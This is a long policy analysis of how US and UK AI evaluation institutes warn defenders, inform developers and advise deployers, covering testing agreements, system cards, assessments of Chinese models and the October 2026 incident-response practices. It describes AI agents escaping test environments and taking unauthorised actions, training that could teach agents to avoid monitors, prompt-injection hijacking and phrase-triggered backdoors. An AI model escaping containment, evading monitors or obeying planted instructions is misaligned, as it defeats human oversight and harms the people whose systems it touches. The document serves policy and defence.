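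A better reply is that the hospital doesn't have to match the gang week by week. Tested backups and prompt software updates help against many kinds of attack, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has been urging organisations to take such basic measures. The reply is much weaker in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even with a very good protein model, defenders might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a worse one, and a new vaccine or drug can take years. Toner concedes that if progress is very fast, or several threats arrive together, the buffer may be too short to prevent a catastrophe.

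### How many weeks a warning leaves

The time defenders have to prepare is the lag minus the time the institute takes to issue a warning. If the lag is 17 weeks (about four months), and the institute spends 3 weeks testing the model and 4 weeks clearing its warning with the developer and other agencies, defenders have 17 − 3 − 4 = 10 weeks. The testing and clearance times are illustrative, but longer ones could easily use up the time defenders have.

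| Case | Lag (weeks) | Testing | Clearance | Left for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 17 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Lag of seven months | 30 | 3 | 4 | 23 |
| Lag of three months | 13 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| An open-weight rival appears early | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Slow testing | 17 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Slow clearance | 17 | 3 | 14 | 0 |
| All three somewhat worse | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 |

A warning that comes weeks ahead can also be too late for readers who need longer to act. If a hospital needs 12 weeks to replace a vulnerable system, the starting case leaves it exposed for 2 weeks, and a three-month lag leaves it exposed for 6. A bank that can do the same job in 5 weeks would not be exposed in either case. The institute would therefore need to know roughly how long its different readers take to act.

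The institute controls only the testing and the clearance. If it could do both instantly, defenders in the starting case would gain 7 weeks, which is enough for the hospital. If the lag were shorter than 12 weeks, even instant testing and clearance after release would not give the hospital enough time.

Access before release gives the institute a head start that faster work can't. Suppose the developer hands over the model 4 weeks early, close to the 30 days in Trump's June order. The institute then finishes its tests a week before release and clears its warning 3 weeks after release, so defenders get 14 weeks instead of 10. In 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone proposed more notice than that in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. They wanted companies to voluntarily report their test results and use of compute, ideally at least a month before training began and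 again a month before deployment, because the government "cannot see advances in AI capabilities coming".

Delays inside government also reduce the time to prepare. If the institute clears a warning in 4 weeks but the agency that advises hospitals takes another 5 to pass it on, hospitals have 5 weeks left instead of 10.

### Whether a public warning also helps attackers

Criminals can read an institute's reports as easily as hospitals can. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release. That judgment is useful to network defenders, but criminals can also use it to choose which model to download. AISI published the prices of its test runs and reported that its testers got past V4-Pro's refusals just by trying again a few times. A warning about a closed model may also encourage people to attack its safeguards or steal its weights.

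Skilled attackers probably learn little from such reports, since they can download an open-weight model and try it. Less skilled attackers may learn more, and a capable model helps them most. But the information in AISI's report is fairly general. It describes the difficulty of the tasks that a model can solve and how far the model gets in an invented network, and it includes no working attack on a real product.

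An institute could instead warn defenders privately, and sometimes it should. If a model finds a flaw in one brand of router, the institute can tell the manufacturer and say nothing publicly until customers have a fix. But if a model makes it easy to deceive the staff of any small business, the institute can't contact every business individually. Only a public warning could reach most of them, and the accompanying advice, such as checking unusual payment requests by phone, would help an attacker very little.

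The case for publishing is therefore strongest when there are many defenders and the advice is general, and weakest when a few people could fix the problem quietly or nobody could fix it for years. A report that a model had found a new way to make a pathogen more infectious would alert attackers long before anybody had a vaccine. An institute would need rules for withholding such details, but those cases don't justify withholding a warning about phishing emails.

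### Why private parties supply too little information

A good test of whether models can attack hospital networks is useful to every hospital, insurer and software supplier. One hospital's use of the results doesn't reduce what others can learn from them, and once the results are public it is hard to charge for them. Economists call information like this a public good and expect markets to produce too little of it.

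*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI tests. Society does best with the investment that maximises *V*(*B*) − *C*(*I*), where *V*(*B*) is the value to society of a test with validity *B*, and *C*(*I*) is the cost of investing an amount *I* in it. A private producer captures only a fraction α of the value, so it maximises α*V*(*B*) − *C*(*I*) and invests less. If an improvement to the hospital test costs $2 million and is worth $10 million in total to its users, a company that can earn 10 percent of that value gets back only $1 million, so it doesn't make the improvement. The result assumes that α is less than 1, which is reasonable for published results but less so for a confidential report that a consultancy sells to a single bank.

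Two other problems make the shortage worse. A test stops distinguishing between the best models once all of them can pass it, so somebody has to keep paying experts to write harder questions. And when test scores affect a company's sales or reputation, the company has a reason to push for questions that its own models answer well. Esposito and Zhang therefore expect too few independent tests, and too many that favour the companies' own models.

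Companies may also be slow to share what they know. Egan, Michaels and Withers give an example in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. Google promised at a summit in 2024 to report publicly on its systems' capabilities. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, it published a brief document three weeks after launch and a fuller safety evaluation after more than a month. Sixty British parliamentarians were among the critics. In the 17-week example, a three-week delay would use up almost a third of the time defenders have.

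Still, private organisations do supply a good deal of information. Developers publish reports on their own models, and the non-governmental group Epoch AI published an estimate of the general lag before AISI published its first estimate for hacking. Developers that want to sell to hospitals and banks also have a commercial reason to show that their products are reliable. So the shortage is narrower than the economic argument alone suggests. It is most serious for tests that need secret knowledge, models that outsiders can't yet use, and dangerous skills that no customer will pay a company to measure.

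Government demand for information could reduce how much is produced, because a laboratory that expects to share a bad result may decide not to run the test. To address this risk, Mulani and Whittlestone suggested promises about how officials would use the information, and possibly some protection from liability.

### What government can add, and the Mythos release

A company can ask its model how to build a nuclear weapon, but it may lack the secret knowledge needed to tell whether the answer would work. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on this problem since early 2024. Egan and colleagues cite the partnership as an example of government having knowledge about nuclear, biological and cyber threats that private companies lack. An evaluation institute also has no model to sell, and in principle it can test rival developers' models in the same way and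 compare them. But governments have their own interests. CAISI's mandate includes promoting American technology, so a reader might trust its verdict on a Chinese model less than its verdict on an American one.

A government could have these advantages, but the US government made poor use of them in April 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could carry out large cyberattacks with much less human help than earlier models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that the government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of warnings that such models were coming. By its account, in the days after the release, the White House hurriedly set up an interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called the heads of banks to an impromptu meeting. Only some agencies had access to the new models. CISA, the agency responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure,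 still had no access to Mythos weeks later.

IFP was arguing for a much larger CAISI budget, so it had a reason to emphasize the government's failures. It also doesn't explain why CISA lacked access. The cause could have been Anthropic's choice of whom to admit, a dispute between agencies or slowness. More money for CAISI would solve only some of these problems.

The episode is still evidence against the claim that a government body can do the job better, at least as Washington was then organised. It is weaker evidence against the testing itself, since AISI did measure the jump in ability and the two models prompted international warnings. The greater difficulty in the United States seems to have been getting knowledge, and the models themselves, to the officials who needed them.

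Epoch AI or a consultancy would have struggled to arrange the meeting with the banks, since few chief executives decline a meeting with the Treasury but many might decline one with a private organisation. But the banks already employ large security teams. A small water company is more likely to depend on advice from CISA, which couldn't yet try the model it would have to advise on.

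## Informing developers

An institute's findings usually reach the developer first, and only the developer can change the model. A hospital, for example, can back up its records in case criminals use a new model to attack it, but it can't make the model refuse to help them. If an institute tests the model before release, the developer can fix a problem while hardly anyone outside the company has access.

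### Agreements with five US companies

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first two testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties intend to do that is usually less binding than a contract. According to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), the institute would receive major new models before and after their release and work with each company on ways to measure and reduce risks. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reports that the institute also planned to give both companies feedback jointly with the UK institute.

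On 5 May 2026 the institute's successor, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, but doesn't explain the changes. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the older partnerships "ongoing".

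By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some of unreleased advanced models. The total also includes evaluations done after release, and NIST gives no breakdown, so the total doesn't show how many models the government tested before release or how many tests led to a change.

Every major US laboratory was now taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, although Meta was not among the five participants. Anthropic's participation is more surprising because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March for refusing to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still unresolved. Anthropic still kept its agreement with CAISI, perhaps because it valued the tests or perhaps just to avoid another quarrel with the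 government.

On 11 May, Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the Commerce Department had removed its notice about the three new agreements. The link led to an error page and later to CAISI's own site, and the reason wasn't clear. The text is still available in an email bulletin from NIST. The testing continued, according to two people familiar with the centre who spoke to Transformer for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

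### A test from agreement to system card

Suppose a company has built an agent that books travel through a web browser and wants to release it in six weeks. Before an institute can test the agent, the company and the institute need an agreement. The agreement gives the company an office to deal with and expertise it may lack. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said CAISI's technical, scientific and national security expertise complements Microsoft's own tests. But the company can decline to sign. NIST's announcement mentions no penalty for staying out, no deadline for handing over a model and no duty to act on the results.

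Next, the company gives the evaluators access. NIST says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a safeguard makes the model refuse every question about poison gas, the evaluators can't tell whether it could answer them. This matters because someone might later get past the refusal or steal the weights. The evaluators also need the ordinary version, with its safeguards working, to test how easily a user could get past them. The company learns most if it supplies both versions, but it can refuse to supply either, withhold its internal tools, or give access so late that the evaluators have only a few days.

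The evaluators then try to make the agent do something harmful. In the United States, experts from other agencies may join them through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on the national security risks of AI. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, so a company can benefit from knowledge that it couldn't lawfully obtain itself. But the company may learn less from a classified test than from an open one. If officials can't reveal their questions, the company might find out that the agent gives useful advice about nuclear weapons, but not which advice was useful. The company can refuse to help the evaluators with technical problems, and it doesn't have to postpone the release if they need more time.

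Suppose evaluators discover that a hidden instruction on a hotel's web page makes an AI agent forward a customer's emails to a stranger. They report this privately to the agent's developer, because criminals could learn the trick from a public report before anyone had a fix. The report is most useful if it contains the exact steps, so that the developer's engineers can reproduce the problem. The developer can dispute or ignore the finding.

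The company has less control over who else in government hears about the flaw, since members of the taskforce work for agencies with their own interests. The Commerce Department, which NIST belongs to, blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days after CAISI had apparently tested one of them. Transformer reports that the tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among officials and advisers close to the president. Even so, another company might reasonably wonder who in government would see a bad result.

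To repair the agent, the company could retrain the model to ignore instructions on web pages, add a filter that looks for them, or make the agent ask the customer before it sends an email. Customers may not like an agent that keeps asking for permission, and a strict filter may block harmless pages. The institute can recommend a repair, but the company can choose a cheaper one or release the agent as it is.

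A retest shows whether the repair also works against variations of the original trick. A filter that catches a hidden sentence in English might miss the same sentence in Portuguese. The company can refuse a retest, and will probably be most tempted to when the release date is close and its engineers think they have solved the problem. The US agreements also cover assessments after release, but by then customers are already using the agent.

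Finally, the company publishes a system card, its own report on the agent's tests and risks. A bank considering the agent may be reassured that a government body has tested it. But the company writes the card, so it can mention the test and leave out the flaw, or not mention the institute at all. Readers could compare the card with a published report from the institute, but in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, so for American tests they usually have only the developer's version.

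### Repairs that developers have reported

*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI's account of a year's work with both institutes, describes two cases. In one, CAISI's work uncovered two vulnerabilities new to the company, as CyberScoop also reported. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The company already worked with selected outside testers, so the case is some evidence that a government team can find flaws a developer's usual testers miss.

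In the other case, from May 2025, the UK institute ran weekly tests of the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. It used tools that OpenAI doesn't give the public, and OpenAI credits this arrangement with speeding up improvements. Weekly tests make repairs much easier to check. If the company changes a filter on Monday, the evaluators can attack the new version within days, without negotiating a separate retest.

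OpenAI is the source for both repairs, and it has an obvious interest in seeming responsive. NIST also publicised the collaboration, in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, but it has an interest in seeming useful. Developers and institutes have little reason to publicise a finding that a developer ignored, because the developer would look careless and the institute might lose access to the next model. Published successes therefore don't show what share of findings lead to a repair.

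### Which institute the system cards credit

According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found but none from CAISI, its American counterpart. Both companies are American and have agreements with CAISI.

Transformer concludes that the UK institute has been better at this work, and notes that it has far more money and staff. Those resources probably explain part of the difference, but there are at least two other reasons. CAISI does some of its work in classified settings, and companies can't publish classified findings. CAISI also often receives models with their safeguards removed. An evaluator can measure how much such a model knows about hacking, but can't find vulnerabilities in the missing safeguards. The institute that spent more time attacking safeguards would therefore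 get more credit in a card's list of vulnerabilities.

The two flaws that CAISI found for OpenAI in 2025 show that its staff can do this kind of work. CAISI may be absent from the later cards because it found nothing, because what it found is secret or because the companies left it out. A bank or hospital reading the cards can't tell which, and would reasonably give more weight to the British tests, whose results it can see.

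### The incident practices of October 2026

Besides reporting privately to a company, an institute can use what it has learned to write guidance for companies it has never tested. For example, the US centre published ten AI incident response practices with the NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026. The practices draw partly on the centre's experience of testing advanced models and their safeguards, and partly on older guidance about cyberattacks, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

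NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) divides its practices into five stages. The examples below come from that document and a law firm's summary in the National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Give an agent only the access its task needs; run drills |
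| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Place "canaries" that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence<br>6. Shutting down unwanted activity | Preserve the model's weights and its rejected actions; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Checking containment before a restart | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it |
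| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Informing the public | Tell an organisation whose systems the agent passed through, even if they weren't its final target |

The document defines a "control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed them to take. The actions must also compromise explicit or implicit rules, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to limit the task or maintain human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that didn't become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

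Suppose a developer tells an agent to attack a copy of a shop's website inside a sealed network. If the agent finds a way onto the internet and attacks the real shop, that is a control incident. If it finds a way out but a monitor shuts it down just before it leaves, that is probably a near-miss. But if a criminal has planted a message in the test files telling the agent to attack the real shop, the agencies treat the attack as instructed and don't count the message as the primary cause of a control incident.

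A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident starts with the AI system itself and may involve no hacking. For example, an AI agent could make an unauthorised payment. A developer's security team might never look for such a payment if it only watches for intruders.

Some of the advice deals with problems that ordinary software doesn't have. If an agent escapes during training, the developer can't simply restart the training, because the process may have rewarded the escape. Penalising the agent whenever a monitor notices an escape could teach it to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore recommend recovery methods that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect. They also suggest using models from a different family to cross-check the facts of an incident, presumably because a model from the same family might share the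 escaped agent's faults.

CISA said the guidance was particularly for organisations handling unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. Developers often give the US centre such models to test, so it has as much reason as the companies to follow the practices. A developer could reasonably ask about the centre's monitors and shutdown procedures before handing over a model.

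Under Practice 9, the agencies also ask developers to voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to the US centre and the NSA, once the developers have met any legal duty to report. If three companies each have one agent that escapes through the same test software, each may dismiss it as a one-off. An office that received all three reports could warn the software's other users. It would have to protect the companies' identities, or other companies might not report their own incidents.

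The co-founder of the security firm Mitiga objected in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices are mainly for developers and neglect the organisations their agents attack. His firm's business gives him an interest in the matter, but his figures deserve attention. Four leading laboratories disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October, and his own count is more than 80. About half reached an outside party. He also criticises the practices for excluding planted instructions, and points out that the recommended monitoring doesn't cover the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

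The last of these criticisms is the most useful to developers, who could add such records to their monitoring now. The complaint about victims is only partly fair, because Practice 8 asks developers to notify victims and the October document was not the government's only advice on agents. In May, CISA (2026) had published guidance on adopting agents carefully, with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

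### Developers without an agreement

A start-up with 12 employees might train an open-weight model further on its own data and sell the result as a customer-service agent. Without an agreement with an institute, it would not receive a private report. If the UK institute published a test of the original model, the start-up could learn something about that model, but not whether its own training had weakened the safeguards, which may be what it most needs to know.

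More agreements would help only a little at the pace of the American programme. At two evaluations a month, CAISI would need more than four years to test 100 models once each. Small firms that modify other developers' models could easily push the number to be tested above 100.

Guidance reaches such firms more easily, because anyone can read it. With a few days' work and little money, the start-up could set clear limits for its agent and restrict the agent's internet access. Hiring independent auditors, keeping the evidence the agencies recommend and having staff ready to investigate an escape would be much harder. The agencies wrote the October practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. A small firm would have to work out for itself which practices are worth the money. A list of the five cheapest useful measures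 might help it more than all ten practices.

Other guidance is less finished. In March, NIST (2026) published a report on monitoring AI systems after release. It collects current methods and unanswered questions from three workshops and a literature review, and records repeated calls for more guidance. On 24 November the US centre asked for public comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on how to measure "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A start-up that can't afford a biological trial still won't be able to run one, but the draft may help it judge trials run by others.

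Small developers can at least help write the guidance. NIST invited AI developers in general to a workshop on incidents in May, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended. NIST is now exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. It also plans to revise its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible second part on misuse and malfunction as well as cyberattacks, so the revised guide may help small firms more than a document written for the leading laboratories.

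An institute could also pass on individual findings. The hidden instruction on the hotel's web page might work against every agent that operates a browser, including the start-up's. Once the travel company has fixed its agent, the institute could describe the flaw to other developers in general terms, without naming the company. Waiting for the fix leaves the start-up's customers exposed, but sharing the flaw sooner may make the travel company less willing to hand over its next model.

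## Informing deployers

A hospital or bank usually can't fix the model it uses, but it can choose a different one, limit what the model can access, or do without it. It needs information that helps it make those choices.

Suppose a housing charity wants an agent that reads tenants' emails and books repairs. Its manager would have five questions:

- Does the model book the right repair nearly every time?
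- Could somebody hijack it by hiding an instruction in an email?
- Does it carry hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor that changes how it acts when it meets a certain phrase?
- What does each correct booking cost?
- How does it fail with this charity's tenants, some of whom write in Somali or just send a photograph?

A developer has to consider the worst thing any user might do, such as making nerve gas. The charity can ignore most of that because its tenants use the agent to book repairs. It cares much more about ordinary mistakes. If the agent books 50 repairs a week and gets 2 percent of them wrong, a plumber goes to the wrong flat about once a week.

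### What a test of the bare model leaves out

An institute usually tests a model with a few standard tools. The charity would use the model as one part of a system, along with its own instructions, a repairs database, an email filter and an employee who checks the bookings. Any of these can change the result.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a small example of how instructions can affect a model's scores. For three maths tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that tells the model how to lay out its answer and asks how confident it is. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without the prompt. On the same tests, GLM-5.2 was within 3 points of all four comparison models. The wording of the instructions mattered more than the choice of model, which is relevant to deployers because they write their own instructions.

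A test of the bare model also can't show how well a deployer's precautions work. For example, a hijacked agent does less damage if it can only suggest bookings than if it can also pay the plumber. The test is still useful for drawing up a shortlist, because if one model obeys planted instructions far more often than another, the charity has good reason to start with the less susceptible one.

### The assessments of Chinese models

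The US centre's main public information for deployers is a series of assessments of Chinese models, mostly open-weight ones. The Trump administration told CAISI to publish them in its AI Action Plan. CAISI published the first, of DeepSeek, in September 2025 and had published five by July 2026.

| Model and date | Main comparisons | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks, including security and censorship | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
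| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, three DeepSeek models | 8 capability benchmarks; censorship in four languages | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 capability benchmarks; cost on 7 of them | About eight months behind the best US models |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 capability benchmarks; hijacking; safeguards | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
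| Kimi K3, July 2026, with the UK institute | GLM-5.2 and the leading closed models | Hacking only | Better than GLM-5.2, well below the best closed models |

The most alarming security results came from the first assessment, reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common trick for getting past refusals, the same model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

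The Kimi K2 Thinking assessment shows why a deployer's setting matters. CAISI asked the model politically sensitive questions and counted how often it agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. It agreed with about 26 percent of them in Chinese and 7 percent in English. A library that tested the model only in English would underestimate how often its Chinese-speaking visitors would see answers that agree with those talking points.

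The assessments have also differed on cost. In 2025, one American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best for 35 percent less on average. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more (CAISI, 2026). CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model that was neither much weaker on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token, the unit of text that developers charge for.

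List prices would have been a poor guide here, because DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for uncached input ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens) but less for output. CAISI compared the full cost of completing each task, which is much more useful. But it counted only tasks that both models solved, and deployers also pay for failures. If an agent handles each repair for 10 cents but an employee spends ten minutes correcting every fifth one, the employee's time is the main expense.

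### Disputes over the comparisons

CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind depends on how it combined nine benchmarks into one score. It used a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. If model *i* has ability θ<sub>i</sub> and task *j* has difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, the chance of success is

*p*<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)

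where σ is a function that converts the difference into a probability. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that three benchmarks account for most of this gap. The three are ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning; PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in a different programming language; and a set of hacking puzzles. CAISI ran only some of the puzzles on V4 Pro and estimated its results on the rest. The scores support the objection, since V4 Pro was 33 to 39 points behind GPT-5.5 on these three benchmarks and at most 7 points behind on the other six.

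CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand, so it didn't pick these three to make DeepSeek look bad. Developers also can't train their models on the questions in a private test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro seemed only about two months behind. But outsiders can't check a private test, and a firm that wants to summarise contracts may not care about any of the three disputed skills.

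Brand and Lambert also criticise CAISI for testing coding in a simple set-up. Programmers use models in products such as Claude Code. Some developers train their models to work with such products, and a model may do much better in one than in a basic loop with a fixed budget. They disagree about what better tests would show. Brand thinks open models are close to the leaders in practice, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead. A deployer can partly avoid this dispute by testing its shortlisted models in the product its staff will use.

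Hartford is harsher in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, where he calls the 2025 report protectionism disguised as security research. He makes open models that don't refuse requests, so he has a stake in the matter. He wrongly complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, when the comparison included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. But CAISI did leave out Llama and Mistral, which a business looking for a model to run itself might well consider.

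Hartford's more useful criticism is that the report blurred the different ways of using DeepSeek. A company that uses DeepSeek's own service sends its data to servers in China, but DeepSeek doesn't receive the data if the company runs the weights on its own machine or on a server rented from a host it trusts. Running a model locally doesn't prevent hijacking, though. If a local agent can send email, a planted instruction could make it send the company's files to a stranger.

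He also stresses that the 2025 report contains no evidence of backdoors, and suggests that doubters run the weights and watch their network traffic. That might catch software that secretly contacts its maker, but not a model that writes safe code until a certain phrase makes it write unsafe code. CAISI's mandate includes looking for backdoors, but IFP describes building tests for them as an open research problem, so for now deployers can't expect an institute to tell them that a model has no backdoors.

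### A water utility considers GLM-5.2

Suppose a water utility wants to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so that plans of its pipes and pumps never leave the building. The model would read inspectors' notes and customers' emails and draft work orders for repair crews. It would have no connection to the pumps or the chlorine supply.

The utility's engineers read CAISI's assessment with their five questions in mind.

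| Question | What CAISI found | What the utility must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Is it reliable? | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, with no test of water-industry work | Measure errors on its own past notes |
| Is it safe against hijacking? | No public attack succeeded; weaker than closed US models against tailored attacks | Attack the finished system through its own inbox |
| Does it carry hidden behaviour? | No test | Limit the damage, since it can't rule this out |
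| What does it cost? | No test | Price the hardware, electricity and corrections |
| How does it fail here? | No test | Try storm days, bad handwriting and local place names |

The hijacking result is probably the most valuable. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on each model, hiding instructions in emails, calendar events or documents to achieve four malicious goals. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. The utility's agent would also read emails and documents, so the test resembles its real work. CAISI then used software that keeps generating new attacks for a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but this test covered only one malicious goal and one place to hide the instruction.

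CAISI also corrected Z.ai's sales claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no results for hijacking or safeguards, so without CAISI the utility would have had to rely on other outside testers or do all the testing itself.

The utility's inspectors don't need help with hacking or biology, so the model's willingness to provide it matters mainly because attackers could use the model against the utility. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten long tasks that involved building an attack on browser software. Anyone who runs the weights can also remove the refusals. The engineers should therefore pass the assessment to whoever protects the utility's network, even if they decide not to use the model.

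CAISI ran a compressed version of the model on powerful data-centre chips, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. If the utility compresses the model further to fit cheaper machines, it will be using a version CAISI did not test. The utility could pay for Z.ai's online service instead of using its own servers, but CAISI warns that results there may differ, especially for security and safeguards.

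The utility could measure reliability by having the model draft work orders from 200 old inspection notes and asking an experienced supervisor to mark them. If the supervisor finds no serious errors, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate of such errors at about 3 divided by the number of trials, with 95 percent confidence. Here that is 3 ÷ 200 = 1.5 percent. If the utility issues 10,000 work orders a year, up to 150 could still be seriously wrong. If the supervisor found no serious errors in 1,000 work orders, the limit would fall to 30. Both limits assume that the old notes resemble future ones, so the sample should include burst mains in January as well as routine checks in June.

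The utility can't test every phrase that might trigger a backdoor, but it can let the model read only the files it needs, keep it off the internet, and have a supervisor approve each order before a crew leaves. These precautions also help against hijacking and ordinary mistakes, so they are worth taking even if the model has no backdoor.

The assessment dated quickly. CAISI published it on 17 July, a month after the model came out, and SemiAnalysis reports that an outside evaluator had scored the model's successor, GLM-5.3, by 18 August. But the utility can keep using the old weights for as long as it likes, whereas the developer of a closed model decides when to withdraw a version. The utility's own test results stay relevant while it uses those weights. If it moves to GLM-5.3, it should repeat the tests.

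### Testing programmes, procurement and shared warnings

A water company shouldn't have to do all this alone, and the US government has several other projects that might help. They are at very different stages.

NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation programme in July 2026. The programme belongs to NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from the US centre. Developers submit models, which NIST tests on unseen data. Bennet (2026) reports in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that the first three tasks all involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST launched the programme with results from a single model and plans to add very few tests and models in the first of four phases.

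The programme is much too small to help most deployers yet, but it invites organisations with data to take part, which could matter more in the long run. A fire service with thousands of labelled photographs could offer them as the basis for a test. Developers would then have a reason to improve their models at tasks the service needs done, and the service could compare those models without designing a whole testing system itself.

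Help with government purchasing has a clearer customer. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to support the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs USAi, a platform where federal agencies can test and use AI tools. MeriTalk reports that CAISI will choose benchmarks, interpret the results and do hands-on testing. According to Executive Gov, it will also help develop ways to evaluate how employees work with the tools, guidelines for testing before use and methods for measuring performance afterwards. The housing charity had similar questions. This work was still planned when the agencies signed the agreement, and a private company would benefit only if the government shared the methods outside USAi.

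The AI Agent Standards Initiative concerns a problem that deployers can't easily solve by testing. The charity's repair agent may have to deal with a plumbing firm's booking agent, and neither organisation controls the other's software. A common standard could, for example, specify how an agent proves whom it works for and what record it keeps of its actions. The charity could then ask for the standard in its contracts. The US centre can only help industry write voluntary standards, so buyers wouldn't benefit until enough suppliers had adopted them.

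The proposed Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) would deal with problems that appear after deployment. According to IFP, banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure would report AI-enabled attacks and vulnerabilities to AI-ISAC, which would alert the others. If one water company discovered that a fake supplier invoice could hijack its AI agent, others could block similar invoices the same day. The Department of Homeland Security, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the US centre would run AI-ISAC together.

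The AI Action Plan, which isn't legally binding, proposed the AI-ISAC, and weeks after the Mythos release IFP still described it as something to establish. IFP also thinks a small US centre could do very little for the AI-ISAC. Even a well-staffed centre would depend on operators' willingness to report embarrassing incidents and on small utilities having someone to read the alerts.

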